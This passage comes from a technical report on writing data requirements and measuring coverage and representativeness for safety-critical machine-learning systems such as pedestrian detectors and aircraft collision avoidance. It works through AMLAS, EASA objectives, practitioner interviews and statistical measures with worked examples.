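AMLAS requires a team to consider four properties of the data. Relevance is how well the data match the system and its surroundings. Completeness is what this report calls coverage. Accuracy concerns measurement, processing and labels. Balance concerns the number of examples for each class or condition, and in practice it often means equal numbers, whatever the proportions in use. The two York examples turn these properties into requirements such as these:

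| Property | Pedestrians at crossings (Gauerhof and colleagues) | Stop signs (Paterson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings of types found on UK roads; camera position like the car's | Road signs found on UK roads |
| Completeness | A "sufficient range" of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, occlusion and system faults | Images of each viable combination of the listed values |
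| Accuracy | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | Boxes that contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Balance | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | Equal numbers for each sign in the highway code |

The limit on box size traces back to a hazard. If a label left out a pedestrian's arm, a model could appear to locate that person to within 50 centimetres when it had not. Very large boxes would avoid this but would teach the model that empty road contains people.

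The completeness requirements for the crossing are harder to check, because all five use the word "sufficient". An auditor could not tell whether a dataset with three rainy afternoons meets them. An auditor can check the stop-sign version once someone has decided which combinations are viable.

The requirement for equal numbers of each sign has the weakest justification. None of the three safety requirements for stop signs implies it. Paterson and colleagues describe meeting it by merging the signs for different wild animals into one class and leaving out surplus images of speed limit signs. After the merge, the model can no longer tell one animal sign from another, and using fewer images of speed limit signs is unlikely to make the car safer. A requirement based on hazards would instead specify more examples of the signs that are most harmful to confuse.

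Balance matters more when a group has too few examples to learn from or test on. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model from the AI company DeepMind that predicts acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6 per cent of its data, although doctors would use it for women too.

AMLAS also requires a report explaining why data that meet the data requirements should make it possible to train a model that meets the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues suggest supporting this explanation with expert review and statistical analysis, so it depends heavily on who reviews it.

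Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD against their own list. Its videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they include no pelican crossings, a British type of crossing where pedestrians operate the lights. The researchers found no umbrellas, waterproof jackets, runners, people with disabilities, fog or sunsets, and noted a lack of people with different skin colours. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car, but the safety requirement concerns people 50 metres away. They conclude that JAAD is not sufficient for this use, though such datasets can help a team refine its requirements.

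They were more lenient about the camera. They required images like those from the car's own sensors because lenses differ in distortion, darkening at the edges and colour fringing. But they accepted JAAD because its resolution was compatible, even though they noted elsewhere that it came from consumer video cameras. A requirement that named the lens properties would have been harder to meet.

### Review after the first tests

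The team learns things from the first trained model that no expert knew in advance. Gauerhof and colleagues broke down their detector's miss rate by pedestrian height and occlusion. For unobstructed pedestrians, the miss rate was 47 per cent at heights of 50 to 75 pixels and 8 per cent at 100 to 200 pixels. For the smallest pedestrians with more than three-quarters of the body hidden, it was 62 per cent. Small figures are mostly distant, so the detector was weakest at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop, and JAAD had few examples at those distances. The team should therefore collect more images of distant pedestrians before it adds more kinds of weather.

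The list of factors does not explain one of the same results: pedestrians 400 to 600 pixels tall had a miss rate of 11 per cent, higher than the 7 per cent for those of 200 to 400 pixels. People so close to the camera may have been partly outside the frame, or there may have been few of them in the training data. After a result like this, the team should return to step 4.

Tests can also help set a limit. Paterson and colleagues describe adding more and more artificial fog to images until the stop-sign detector fails its requirement, which in their illustration happens at a strength of 0.5. The team first has to work out what visibility in metres that strength corresponds to. If the fog in normal operation is always weaker, the team can argue that the model is robust enough. If it isn't, the team can collect more foggy images or exclude dense fog from the ODD.

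### What each expert supplies

The procedure needs three kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them. Domain experts, such as road safety officers or doctors, know which situations occur and which of them matter. Machine-learning experts know what causes a model to make mistakes. Safety experts know which errors cause harm and how often the system can tolerate them.

An example in the AMLAS guidance shows how data requirements can go wrong without enough domain knowledge. For a model that predicts how long patients with liver failure will live, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring patients with bilirubin levels across the range from 5.13 to 32.49. This appears to be the normal range, but patients with liver failure often have much higher levels because a failing liver does not clear bilirubin from the blood. The range is only a minimum, but a liver specialist would probably notice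 at once that a dataset could meet it while containing few of the patients for whom the model is meant.

Domain experts can also miss cases, because they tend to know what is hard for people, and other things may be hard for a model. For example, a driver barely notices that a camera sits higher on one car than on another, and never sees a compressed image. Paterson and colleagues add combinations to their verification data that are difficult for human drivers, such as fog with low light and a partly hidden sign. They also add cases that were difficult for earlier autonomous systems, which a driving instructor would be unlikely to know about.

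Safety experts can set limits that are hard to express in the measures developers use. Paterson and colleagues translate the three stop-sign requirements into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and the position of the boxes, so a model could reach 0.90 by doing well on nearby signs while missing too many distant ones. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the team would still have to show that the score guarantees all three requirements. The safety expert also has to explain which errors are worse. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70, but ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

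One hazard for the pedestrian detector is that the car fails to brake for someone crossing in heavy rain at night, and it shows how the three work together. The domain expert starts with "The data shall include pedestrians crossing at night in heavy rain." She adds that people in the rain run, pull up hoods, hold umbrellas in front of their faces and cross wherever they are.

The machine-learning expert asks how this appears in camera images. Wet roads reflect headlights as bright streaks, oncoming cars cause glare, and video compression can remove faint detail from dark areas. He therefore wants images from the camera that the car will use, after its normal compression. He also wants images of the same streets in the same weather without pedestrians, so that the model does not learn to treat rain at night as a sign that a pedestrian is present.

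The safety expert asks when a miss would be dangerous. A pedestrian 200 metres away can wait, and one five metres away is too late, so she sets a range of distances based on the car's speed and brakes. She also objects to counting images. Filming one person for three seconds gives 90 frames but only one encounter. The requirement might now read:

"For each posture and each type of clothing, the test data shall contain at least N separate encounters with pedestrians 25 to 60 metres ahead, on lit and unlit streets at night in heavy rain. At least a third of these encounters shall include oncoming headlights. All images shall come from the production camera after normal compression. The data shall include as many images of the same streets without pedestrians as with them. These requirements address the hazard that the car fails to brake for a person crossing."

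N depends on how often the car may miss someone, and a later section shows how to calculate it. The one-third share for headlights is a judgement, and the team should record it as one so that they can correct it using test results. Headlight glare is an extra condition for wet nights because making it a sixth factor would have doubled the number of combinations, most of which would be irrelevant, such as glare at noon.

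### What practitioners find difficult

Interviews with engineers suggest that companies often struggle to write requirements as specific as this. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies, in fields including cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers sorted the difficulties into 17 themes, some of which concerned monitoring models in use.

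Six of the ten interviewees described missing requirements for variety or missing criteria for completeness. Four reported a lack of guidelines for choosing data, which people often selected out of habit. Five found no suitable guidance for developing models in the safety standards their companies used, and three were unsure what conditions the system was meant to handle. One interviewee had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. These two had 20 and 25 years of experience, according to an extended account of the same interviews, *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024).

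*Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included product owners, test engineers, data scientists and a safety engineer, and all of them worked on systems that help a vehicle perceive its surroundings. Seventeen of them discussed how to break down requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts.

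Participants could often work out roughly how accurate the system should be, but had difficulty deciding what this meant for the data and labels. One participant described passing requirements to developers, who then had to work out what accuracy they needed from the data. Things easily got lost with "so many translations on the way". Another participant, who worked on image quality, could measure sharpness objectively but found no simple relation between sharpness and the model's performance.

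Some participants said that direct and frequent contact with the people who would use their results made requirements easier to agree on. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, a master's thesis by Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), also reports poor communication as a difficulty, but it apparently uses the same ten interviews as Heyn and colleagues. Habibullah and colleagues mention an earlier case study in which the developers of vehicle functions were too little involved in defining the ODD.

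These studies are good evidence that experienced engineers find data requirements difficult, but weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is, because the samples are small and company contacts chose many of the interviewees in the first study. The two sets of interviews also share researchers and an industry. Neither study compared models built by joint teams with models built by separate ones, so they do not prove that joint teams build safer models. The main argument for joint work is that one kind of expert can easily spot gaps, like the bilirubin range, that another can easily miss.

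### Factors that nobody lists

Even a good team can only list the factors it thinks of. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, argues that this often leaves the ODD incomplete. Experts may know the range of each parameter, but the relations between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance, especially if they depend on something as complex as the weather.

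The National Academies recommend combining the experts' list with an analysis of collected data. A team records a first set, studies how the examples vary, and compares this with what the experts expected. One classical tool, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the data vary most. Someone then has to look at examples from each end of a direction and identify the difference, which might be between wet and dry roads or between two cameras with different colour settings. The National Academies call such tools a start and say that better ones are needed, particularly for variation that is meaningful to people.

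Christensen and colleagues go further and construct the ODD itself from recorded data. Each recorded condition is a point, with one coordinate for each parameter, such as speed or temperature. Around each point i, the method defines a score that falls with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the new condition x to the recorded point, measured in units of a width that the method sets for that point. The scores then combine into one:

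α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

Suppose there are only two recorded points, one width and two widths away from x. Their scores are 0.607 and 0.135, which combine to 1 − 0.393 × 0.865 = 0.66. The condition x counts as inside the ODD if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which the team sets using recorded conditions it held back. If the team also has examples it knows are outside the ODD, the method narrows the scores around nearby points until those examples fall clearly below the threshold.

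An operational design domain (ODD) built from recorded data can capture relations between variables that a list of separate ranges would miss. For example, cars drive fast and make tight turns, but not at the same time. Separate ranges for speed and turning radius would include that combination, while an ODD built from recorded driving would probably leave it out. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a case from aviation.

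But the team has to identify the parameters in advance. The method can find how speed and turning radius are related only if both were recorded. It also assumes continuous parameters, so it does not apply directly to factors such as clothing or posture. And it merges near-identical records, so the number of times a condition occurred has no effect on the shape of the ODD. EASA's definition includes the distribution of each parameter, so the team would have to supply that separately.

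A more serious problem is that a condition can be absent from the data either because it never occurs or because nobody recorded it. If the developer with a million sunny images from one city derived an ODD from them, the ODD would include only sunny days in that city, and the data would cover it very well. Practitioners interviewed by Heyn and colleagues reported difficulties with a design domain that depends on the available data, so companies already have this problem without deriving the ODD mathematically. A data-derived ODD can correct the experts' description of conditions that the team has recorded, but the team still has to choose which conditions to record based on the intended use.

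Experts are also better than data analysis at identifying rare cases. Habibullah and colleagues report that an analysis of how the data are distributed can miss important situations, and one participant said that even images of animals were hard to collect. A road safety officer, for example, would know that deer run onto roads even if the recordings didn't show any.

The combined approach therefore works best for ordinary factors that vary in the data but that nobody thought to list. If the first recordings come from several cities, the team may find that the detector makes more mistakes on cobbled streets and can then add road surface to its list. But if every recording comes from a city with smooth asphalt, the team cannot discover the problem by analyzing the recordings.

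A developer can check the list for missing factors by recording in a city that was not used to write it, running an early model on those recordings, and looking for errors that the listed factors do not explain. Finding none would be mildly reassuring, but only about that city. The test also cannot reveal kinds of object that are not yet in use. Videos recorded before electric scooters came into use could not have shown that they belonged on the list, and a developer can learn about the next such vehicle only by monitoring what happens after release.

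## Measuring coverage and representativeness

Once a team has listed its factors and their values, it can label every recording with them and count the recordings for each combination. The counts show which combinations occur in the data (coverage) and whether they occur in the intended proportions (representativeness).

EASA asks for both properties in its concept paper. Four of its objectives matter most here:

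| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Record the quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and traceable origin |
| DM-07 | Show, among other things, that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
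| LM-16 | Show that the data cover pairs of ODD parameters |

EASA sets no figure for how complete the data must be or how closely the proportions must match, so applicants have to propose and defend their own measures and limits.

### Counting combinations

The pedestrian detector's five factors have 4, 5, 4, 3 and 3 values, which makes 720 full combinations. A cheaper aim than filming all 720 is to include every pair of values, such as heavy rain with an unlit street, or running with dark clothing. Five factors form ten pairs of factors, and the number of pairs of values is

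(4×5) + (4×4) + (4×3) + (4×3) + (5×4) + (5×3) + (5×3) + (4×3) + (4×3) + (3×3) = 143

Each recorded case contains ten of these pairs, and 20 well-chosen cases can include all 143. At least 20 are needed because each case contains only one of the 20 pairs of lighting and weather.

Combination coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur in the data:

combination coverage = different combinations of t values in the data / possible combinations of t values

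The measure checks individual values when t = 1 and pairs of values when t = 2. The robot described in an earlier section, which ignored its instructions, had learned from two camera positions and two instructions, but each camera position came with only one instruction. Its data therefore had 100 per cent coverage of single values and 50 per cent coverage of pairs.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues define such a measure in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* and use it to compare data sets. Suppose the first recordings from the street contain 130 of the 143 pairs, and 13 of those 130 never occur in the training data. The difference is 10 per cent, and the developer can use the 13 missing pairs to decide what to film next.

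Pairwise coverage can still miss most of the combinations that matter. In the set of 20 cases, an unlit street in heavy rain occurs only once, with one posture, one degree of occlusion and one kind of clothing, so the other 35 versions of that scene are missing. The five factors also allow 533 combinations of three values, and 20 cases can contain at most 200 of them.

For rain at night, the previous section requires each posture and each type of clothing on both lit and unlit streets. If that means every combination, there are 24, and the 20 cases contain two of them. A sensible compromise is to cover all pairs across the whole list, and all larger combinations wherever the hazard analysis has found a danger.

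A model can sometimes handle combinations missing from its training data if the data covers the pairs within them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. After training on four tasks that included every object, container and button but only 12 of the 48 possible pairs among them, the robot succeeded in 0.4 per cent of its attempts at other combinations.

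Another set had 16 tasks and contained every pair exactly once. The robot trained on this set succeeded in 78.2 per cent of attempts at the 48 combinations it had never seen. Training on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, gave 78.6 per cent.

The factors in that experiment were independent, because the right way to press a button does not depend on the container. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but its instructions named only the second container. The right place for the first object therefore depended on the instruction about the second. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and reduced the number of pairs of first object and second container from 12 to 9, 6 and 4. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on unseen combinations and more often put both objects in the same container.

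The robot did better on the tasks it had trained on when its training data covered fewer pairs. The worse data would therefore have scored higher on a test set with the same gaps as the training set. The researchers also expect longer tasks to need combinations larger than pairs.

Another weakness of combination coverage is that it counts a combination as present after a single example. One example is enough when testing ordinary software, where a fault triggered by certain inputs appears every time those inputs occur. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repetition, so one example in a million may have no effect on it. They measured how often each combination occurred in an open dataset and trained several classical models on versions with uneven frequencies. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.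 This was a pilot study, but it suggests that evening out the counts does not always improve performance.

A simple way to take frequency into account is to give partial credit. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, calculate the coverage of a driving scene s as

coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n

where c(s) is the number of times the scene occurs in the training data and n is the number considered sufficient. If n is 50 and the data contain ten examples, coverage is 0.2. Braat and colleagues set n to the average count across their scene types, which is convenient but has no connection to risk. (The next section deals with how many cases each combination needs.)

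### Making a large domain countable

Continuous variables such as altitude have infinitely many values, so a team has to divide their ranges into intervals, called bins, before it can count combinations. Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a procedure for this and apply it to the collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group related parameters. For example, type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, as in the pedestrian detector's list. The team should split the group again temporarily to check that it doesn't hide a dangerous difference.
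2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and whether each dependency follows from physics or only from statistics.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to harm.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Check whether each remaining combination of bins contains at least one data point, and list those that don't.

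The distinction in step 2 matters because physics can rule out a combination, while a statistical relationship can only show that it is rare. A team that wants to remove rare combinations therefore needs the certification authority's consent.

For VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues use 100 bins for the relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advice:

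100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations

They then reduce the other aircraft's vertical rate to a single bin, because it flew level in all their simulations. They do the same with the previous advice, because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

Next they remove altitudes from which a collision is out of reach. They count aircraft as dangerously close if they are within 100 feet vertically, and their own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute. With τ seconds to the closest approach, the largest relative altitude that still matters is therefore

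h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ/60) feet

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds before, it is 1,500 feet, the limit of the operational design domain (ODD). A second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules leave 76,416 of the 192,000 combinations, removing 60 per cent.

Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations against these combinations. The data contained 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6 per cent). Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had a different purpose. The check gives the developer a list of the 74,415 combinations missing from the 76,416, and the developer can run a new simulation for each one.

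The physical argument for the altitude limit is convincing, but fixing two variables had removed 99.7 per cent of the combinations before the limit applied. Real aircraft climb and descend, but those in these simulations do not, so full coverage of the 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, since a faulty model could advise the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft. A team that leaves those cases out of its coverage count should test for that fault separately.

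Covering every combination is also stricter than the pairwise coverage in EASA's LM-16, which would require only 11,120 pairs of bins for the three remaining variables (100×32 + 100×60 + 32×60). Coverage also depends on the width of the bins. Halving the width of the altitude bins would double the number of combinations without adding data, so coverage would probably fall. A coverage figure therefore means little without the bin definitions, and two projects can compare their figures only if they divided their ranges the same way.

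### Distance and density measures

Some measures treat each recording as a point in space instead of sorting recordings into bins. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison by Hirschle and colleagues (2024) of three such measures.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. It shows how far the data extend but does not show gaps inside the outline. If a dataset has pedestrians at 25 and 60 metres and none in between, the hull still covers the whole range, and adding a thousand pedestrians at 40 metres does not change it. The hull also takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters.

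Another measure draws a sphere around each data point and counts everything inside it as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius. Suppose the developer has data on pedestrians at 25, 35, 45, 55 and 60 metres. With a radius of 1 metre, the spheres (intervals in one dimension) total 10 metres, or 29 per cent of the 35-metre range. With a radius of 10 metres, they stretch from 15 to 70 metres, or 157 per cent of the range. Excluding the parts beyond the range would reduce the figure to 100 per cent, but the choice of radius would still be arbitrary.

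Kernel density estimation places a bell curve on each point and adds the curves together. The sum is high where there are many recordings and low where there are few, so it can locate sparse regions that the hull would miss. Hirschle and colleagues found it the most promising of the three for domains with many parameters. Somebody still has to choose the width of the curves and the density below which a region counts as a gap, and wide curves can hide a real gap.

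All three measures need meaningful distances between values. Twenty metres is closer to 25 than to 60, but postures such as "crouching", "standing" and "running" have no obvious distances between them. For the pedestrian detector, counting combinations is therefore better for most factors, while density is useful for distance, speed and brightness. The VerticalCAS procedure has the same limitation, as it excludes purely categorical parameters that have no natural order.

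### Choosing a target distribution

To judge whether data are representative, a team needs to know what proportions the data should have, called the target distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible sources for this distribution. A team should use representative real-world data if it has them, and otherwise data from a suitable simulation. If it has neither, it can assume a distribution on physical grounds or, failing that, rely on expert knowledge or an industry standard. If none of these works, the team should mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. It should record the source and reasoning in every case.

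For example, time to closest approach decreases steadily, so recording an encounter at fixed intervals should give about as many records at 50 seconds as at 10. A uniform target distribution therefore follows from how the team records.

Even with real-world data, a team must choose whether to count hours of driving or encounters with pedestrians. A fleet may do a quarter of its driving at night but meet only a tenth of its pedestrians then. If the safety target is set in missed pedestrians per encounter, the target distribution should describe encounters. If it is set in accidents per hour, the team also needs to know the average number of encounters per hour of driving.

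Suppose traffic surveys suggest that 60 per cent of the pedestrian detector's encounters will take place in daylight, 10 per cent at dusk or dawn, 20 per cent on lit streets at night and 10 per cent on unlit streets. The developer's test set has 1,000 encounters:

| Lighting | Target | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 600 | 750 |
| Dusk or dawn | 100 | 100 |
| Lit street at night | 200 | 130 |
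| Unlit street at night | 100 | 20 |

### Three measures of mismatch

The chi-squared test compares the number of cases in each bin with the number expected under the target:

χ² = sum over all bins of (observed − expected)² / expected

For the lighting data, this gives 37.5 + 0 + 24.5 + 64 = 126. If 1,000 independent encounters came from the target distribution, the result would exceed 7.81 only 5 per cent of the time. Since 126 is far above that limit, the test rejects the match. The limit depends on the degrees of freedom, which here equal the number of bins minus one. As a rule of thumb, the test needs an expected count of at least five in every bin.

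EASA names the chi-squared test as one way to check representativeness. In *ForMuLA* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace tried it on a model that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment. According to Stefani and colleagues, they compared the durations of flight phases with bell-shaped target distributions. They reported that the test can reject data that look like a good match by eye, and that small or empty bins make it less reliable. They used a simpler check for completeness, counting combinations of mission and environment and judging the result by eye.

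With large datasets, the chi-squared test flags almost any difference from the target distribution, however small. If the target is 50/50 and the data split 50.5/49.5, 1,000 cases give χ² = 5²/500 + 5²/500 = 0.1, while a million cases give χ² = 5,000²/500,000 + 5,000²/500,000 = 100. The limit for two bins is 3.84, so the larger dataset fails and the smaller one passes, even though both differ from the target by the same half a percentage point.

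The test can also miss a large difference when there are few cases. With 20 cases, a split of 13 to 7 gives a χ² of only 1.8, so a team could pass by collecting very little data. The team needs to know the size of the difference, but the test measures only the strength of the evidence that one exists.

Cramér's V measures the size of the difference by removing the effect of the number of cases n:

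V = √(χ² / n)

The 50.5/49.5 split gives 0.01 whether there are a thousand cases or a million. For the lighting data, V = √(126/1,000) = 0.35.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the target share P of each bin with its share Q in the data:

D = sum over all bins of P × ln(P/Q)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and grows the more they differ. For the lighting data, D = −0.134 + 0 + 0.086 + 0.161 = 0.113. Unlit streets contribute most because the data contain only a fifth of the intended number. The divergence therefore helps to find conditions with too few cases.

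An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million. If the lighting data had no unlit streets, that bin would contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) = 1.15 to the divergence. With a share of one in a thousand, it would contribute 0.46. They report the share they chose and use it for all parameters, but the divergence still depends on that choice whenever a bin is empty.

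They also propose ratings for both measures:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The limits for V come from conventions that the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested for the behavioural sciences. Stefani and colleagues describe both sets of limits as guidance, and no study links either set to accidents or model errors.

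The two scales can also rate the same data differently. For small differences, V² is about twice the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.05, at the upper edge of "excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is "poor". The lighting data are "good" on one scale and "poor" on the other. A team that reports only one measure could choose the one with the better rating, so teams should set their measures and limits before looking at the data.

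### The collision-avoidance study

Stefani and colleagues applied both measures to simulated encounters for VerticalCAS and its sister system HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn. They used files with 1.97 million rows and set most of the targets by expert judgement. A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one data point and both ratings are at least "good". These are the values they report:

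| Parameter | Target shape | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
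| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters pass. Relative altitude best illustrates the difference between coverage and representativeness. The data fill nearly 90 per cent of its bins, but checking only the bins would not reveal that most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads them across 2,800 feet on either side.

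The chi-squared test rejected every parameter, including time to closest approach, whose distribution is almost exactly uniform. The researchers therefore dropped the test as a criterion. As they argue, the rejections are probably due mainly to the size of the dataset. But the test also assumes independent cases, and successive rows from the same simulated flight are closely related.

The reported values of V don't fit the formula, however. For VerticalCAS's time to closest approach, V is 0.0013, and turning the formula around gives

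χ² = n × V² = 1,970,000 × 0.0013² = 3.3

With 100 bins, the test rejects a match only if χ² exceeds about 123, and χ² would average 99 for random samples from the target. A value of 3.3 therefore cannot have led to a rejection. Some of the rows lie outside the ODD and did not count, which would make χ² smaller still.

A possible explanation is that the table uses the version of V described in the paper's discussion, which also divides by the degrees of freedom. If so, the table's values for parameters with 100 bins are too small by a factor of √99, or about 10. The KL values support this. For the distance to the other aircraft, twice the divergence is 0.047, and its square root is 0.22, close to ten times the reported V of 0.0212.

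If this is right, the formula as printed would give relative altitude a V of about 1.7, a clear fail instead of "good". The distance to the other aircraft would drop from "excellent" to "moderate" and no longer pass. The two measures would then show the same failures. Stefani and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence. Empty bins cannot explain the result for bearing, because less than 1 per cent of its bins are empty and an empty bin with a 1 per cent target adds only about 0.09.

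The 89.65 per cent share of filled bins is also odd. With 100 bins, the share should be a whole percentage, so this figure must come from a different division of the range. These problems do not undermine the method, but an applicant who submitted these tables to a regulator would have to recalculate them.

The targets are a more basic problem. Stefani and colleagues concede that relative altitude rated poorly partly because they set a broad target, while realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. For the vertical rate of the aircraft using the system, they assumed a bell curve based on normal flight. But about 30 seconds before the closest approach, the simulated aircraft starts to follow the system's advice to climb or descend, so the vertical rates partly reflect the system being tested. The simulations also had another purpose, and the researchers present the study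 as a demonstration of the process. Its failures are therefore not evidence that VerticalCAS is unsafe.

Checking one parameter at a time can also miss a shortage of important combinations. Suppose a quarter of driving takes place at night, a fifth takes place in rain, and the two are independent. A dataset of 10,000 images should then have about 2,500 night images, 2,000 rain images and 500 images of rain at night. If it has the right totals for night and rain but only one image of rain at night, lighting and weather still match their targets. The dataset also passes a pairwise coverage check, because one image is enough for a pair to count as present. To detect the shortage, the developer has to compare the proportions of pairs with their targets, at least for the pairs named in the hazard analysis.

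### Rare cases and typical proportions

Covering dangerous combinations and matching natural proportions often require different data. If the pedestrian detector's test set had 100 cases of each of the 720 combinations, a quarter of its 72,000 cases would show unlit streets, although only a tenth of encounters in use happen on them. If the developer sampled 72,000 encounters at random, the test set might not include the rarest combinations.

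Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness, because any new data change the mix of combinations. However, filling in the missing combinations then changes the proportions again. Adding one case for each missing combination makes little difference in a dataset of 1.97 million rows, but a thousand cases for each would dominate it.

Testers of conventional software have a similar disagreement. Some choose test inputs in proportion to how often users will encounter them, which gives a good estimate of how often the software will fail in use. Others cover every part of the input space equally. Stefani and colleagues favour equal coverage in their earlier paper, but acknowledge that it can direct effort towards conditions that rarely occur.

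The simplest solution is to keep separate test sets. The developer can use a representative set to estimate how often the detector will err in ordinary use, and a set for each dangerous condition to measure how well it performs in that condition. The results should be reported separately, because an average over all the sets would not reflect the mix of conditions on any real street.

The alternative is to combine the results using weights. If pᵢ is the share of condition i in use and eᵢ is the error rate measured in that condition, the error rate in use is

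p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + … + pₖ × eₖ

The detector described in an earlier section erred in 2 per cent of ordinary scenes and 40 per cent of scenes with rain at night, which made up 1 per cent of all scenes. If half of the test set showed rain at night, the plain average error rate would be 21 per cent. Weighting the two error rates by their shares in use gives 2.38 per cent. The developer can therefore use the same test set to measure the error rate in the dangerous condition precisely and to get a realistic overall figure.

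Weighting requires the developer to know how often each condition occurs in use, and it cannot make up for a condition with no cases. Small groups with large weights also make the result unstable. If ten cases represent a fifth of all driving, one extra mistake among them adds two percentage points to the overall error rate. The weights also correct only for listed conditions, so if all the cases of rain at night were recorded on one street, the weighted result still depends on that street.

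### Whether coverage measures find faults

A high coverage score may have little to do with finding a model's faults. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, write that nobody has shown how measures of data quality help to detect or reduce such faults. One of their examples is a model that marks railway tracks in images. Its test data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, but the images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather and no fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to every test image, the average overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent.

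Coverage had been high because the hand-picked list of labels did not include fog. Adding fog would have lowered the score and exposed the gap, so the example is as much a reason to improve the list as a reason not to rely on counting. The experiment also used artificial fog, which differs from real fog, so it doesn't show how the model would perform on a foggy railway.

In their other example, the missing condition was snow. A stop-sign detector failed to recognise 3.33 per cent of signs in the original test images and 32.6 per cent after the researchers added artificial snow. The missing condition did lead to a serious weakness here, but they did not compare this with the effect of adding another disturbance to conditions that the data already covered. The example therefore can't show that checking coverage is a better way to find weaknesses than trying disturbances at random.

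Sahu and Carlan also tried another kind of coverage, based on the patterns of activity inside the network. Images made to produce the missing patterns raised the share of signs the network failed to detect to 98.33 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret, because an image made to produce an unusual pattern need not resemble anything on a road. Sahu and Carlan treat a fall in performance as a sign of good test data, but by that standard random noise would count as very good test data, so new test cases should also have to be realistic.

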